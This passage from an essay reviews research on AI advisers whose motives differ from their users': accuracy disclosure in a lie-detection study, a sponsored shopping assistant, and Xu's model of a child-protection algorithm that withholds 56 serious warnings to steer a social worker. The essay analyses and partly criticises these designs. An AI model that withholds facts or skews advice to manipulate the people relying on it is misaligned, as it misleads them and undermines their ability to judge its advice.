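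Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure restored people's ability to detect lies when the AI was poor. Without disclosure, people using the worst AI did 4.6 percentage points worse than their own first guesses. With it, their accuracy barely changed. But both groups ended at about 25%, so the difference comes from their first guesses. They made those guesses before they knew about the AI, so the difference was probably due to chance. The results for the AI that was right 40% of the time are better evidence. With that AI, informed participants finished 6.5 points ahead of uninformed ones, although they had started 2 points ahead.

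Disclosing accuracy didn't get people to make full use of the best AI. Anyone who always followed it would have been right 60% of the time, but participants reached only 46% to 48%. On average, they were about 60% confident in their first guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. Learning that the AI was 60% accurate therefore gave them little reason to prefer it to their own judgement. An interface that also showed users their own past accuracy might correct this overconfidence, but the experiment didn't test that.

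An accuracy figure is still easier to act on than a motive, because users can compare it with how often they would be right alone. The figure already reflects any distortion the motive causes, whereas a user who knows only that a bank has an interest must work out what advice would serve that interest, whether the chatbot acts on it and how far it distorts the advice. In the fund experiment, the average investor was right more than half the time alone, so a notice that the chatbot was right only half the time would have given that investor a reason to ignore it.

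But an overall accuracy figure can hide poor advice in the cases where the adviser has a motive to mislead. Suppose no seller pays a shopping assistant in 90% of cases, and its advice is right 95% of the time in those cases but only 45% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a shopper who trusts that figure will follow the sponsored recommendations too. Users would need separate figures for sponsored and unsponsored advice. Those figures should come from someone other than the operator, which could choose easy test cases. In the lie-detection experiment, the figures came from the same transcripts that participants were reading, which would rarely be possible in practice.

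### Choosing what to show and who decides

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies settings where an AI's designer cares about good decisions but its user has other priorities. The designer chooses what the AI will predict and, after each prediction, either acts on it directly or leaves the decision to the user, who has private information. One of the paper's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores go forward automatically, and a social worker who sees the score decides the others.

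Suppose the county considers a missed case three times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, so it wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 25%. The social worker, who has to do the investigating, does so only above 50%. Xu proves that the county gains by leaving the decision to the worker only if the worker's own information can move the estimated risk to either side of the range where the two disagree. In this example, some findings would have to put the risk below 25% and others above 50%.

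Suppose each unnecessary investigation counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed case counts as 3. If the county investigates all of 100 reports that the algorithm gives a 60% risk, 40 investigations are unnecessary, so the total harm is 40. If the county leaves those decisions to the worker, the total harm depends on how good the worker's information is.

| How often the worker's information is right | Risk in a report that looks harmless to the worker | What the worker does with it | Total harm |
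|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | Investigates | 40 |
| 70% | 39% | Drops it | 66 |
| 90% | 14% | Drops it | 22 |

A moderately well-informed worker does more harm than a poorly informed one, who never learns enough to drop a report. Such a worker can't hurt a county that is free to act on the algorithm's score, but can hurt one that must leave every decision to a person. Xu interprets the European Union's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI as requiring a person to make every decision. That is a strict reading, since people can oversee a system without doing so.

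Showing the worker everything the algorithm knows can also backfire. Suppose 135 of 1,000 reports are real cases, and the worker's information is right 90% of the time. The algorithm can sort the reports into 100 with a 90% risk and 900 with a 5% risk. If the worker finds something worrying in a 5% report, the risk rises only to 32%, so the worker drops all 900 and misses the 45 real cases among them. Without any score, the worker would have investigated every report that looked worrying.

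According to Xu's results, the county does best if the algorithm flags only about 44 of the 100 high-risk reports and leaves the other 56 unflagged with the rest. The average risk in the unflagged group is then 10%. A worrying finding raises this to 50%, which is just enough for the worker to investigate, assuming that a worker who is indifferent does what the county prefers. The last column of the table counts both kinds of mistake equally, as the worker does.

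| What the algorithm shows | Harm by the county's standard | Harm by the worker's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 100 |
| Everything it knows | 145 | 55 |
| About 44 high-risk reports | 119 | 100 |

The algorithm now acts as a strategic adviser, withholding 56 serious warnings to change what the worker does with other reports. This helps only by the county's standard. By the worker's own standard, full information is by far the best option, and in Xu's model more information never harms the decision-maker. Withholding information might be defensible when the designer represents children at risk, but that doesn't justify letting a retailer withhold facts from someone buying a laptop for themselves.

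Xu suggests that conflicting priorities could explain why people often make no better decisions with help from accurate algorithms. One study found that clinicians chose antidepressants no more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, and less accurately than the algorithm alone. Overconfidence could produce the same result, as it seems to have done in the lie-detection experiment. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, but Xu acknowledges that it is hard to separate people's biases from their private information in real data.

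The design also requires the county to know the worker's priorities and how good the worker's information is. Xu recommends testing whether users can detect an algorithm that withholds information strategically, because users who notice might stop trusting it. In the example, the worker would keep finding serious cases that the algorithm had not flagged.
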